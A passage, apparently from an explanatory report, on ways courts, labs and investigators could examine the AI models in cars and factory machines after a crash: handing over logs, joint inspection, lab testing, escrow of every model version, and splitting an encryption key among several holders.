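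Handing over recordings reveals little about the model. A car that runs its model ten times a second produces 300 pairs of inputs and outputs in the 30 seconds around a crash. Li and colleagues needed 10,000 queries to copy an object detector, and most of the 300 pictures would be nearly identical. Privacy is a bigger worry, because the recordings also show passers-by and where the driver has been. Separate keys can't recover anything the maker chose not to record.

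In a second arrangement, both sides examine the machine together, as they did in Florida in October 2024. The most useful lesson from that inspection is to copy the memory before anyone switches the computer on. On newer Tesla computers, only the original chip can decrypt the storage, so the chip also has to survive the crash and the maker has to help. If the parties are rivals, a neutral expert can inspect the material, as when a reviewer compared XMotors' code with Tesla's. UN Regulation No. 155 already works partly this way, since it lets a carmaker keep some documents on its own premises as long as it opens them to the approval authority. However, inspections are slow and expensive, and would be hard to justify after a minor crash.

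A laboratory can answer many safety questions by feeding the model test inputs and looking at its outputs. It could do this on a locked computer that the maker supplies, using recorded crashes and altered versions of them. The maker has to trust the laboratory not to train an imitation on the outputs, though a contract and a count of the queries would help. However, a model that fails in 1 percent of situations still has about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent tests, and the same tests would almost certainly miss a fault that appears once in 100,000 situations.

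Depositing a model with an independent party, known as escrow, can help after a crash as well as after a builder's bankruptcy. Cars receive frequent updates, so by the time of a trial, no car may still be using the version involved in the crash. If the maker deposits every version and the car's log records a checksum of the one in use, a court can identify the version involved and have it run again. Twelve versions of 3.5 gigabytes each take up only 42 gigabytes. The deposit must also include the software around the model and a computer that can run it.

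The maker can reduce the risk that a deposited copy leaks by encrypting it and splitting the key among several holders. Suppose the key is 7. The maker picks another secret number, 3, and gives three holders the numbers 7 + 3 = 10, 7 + 6 = 13 and 7 + 9 = 16. The first two holders can subtract 10 from 13 to get 3, and then 3 from 10 to get 7. Any other two can do a similar calculation, but one holder alone cannot work out the key. Real systems use very large numbers and keep only the remainder after a division, so that a single share reveals nothing. If the holders were the maker, a court-appointed expert and a safety authority, the maker could not block an investigation by withholding its share, and one dishonest official could not leak the model alone.

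A small machine builder is unlikely to pay for all this. It can still store the vial machine's logs on a separate drive, encrypted with a key that the factory holds, and keep the key to the weights. The factory's technicians could then find out why the machine rejected a batch without asking the builder, and an accident investigator could read the same logs with the factory's permission or a court order.
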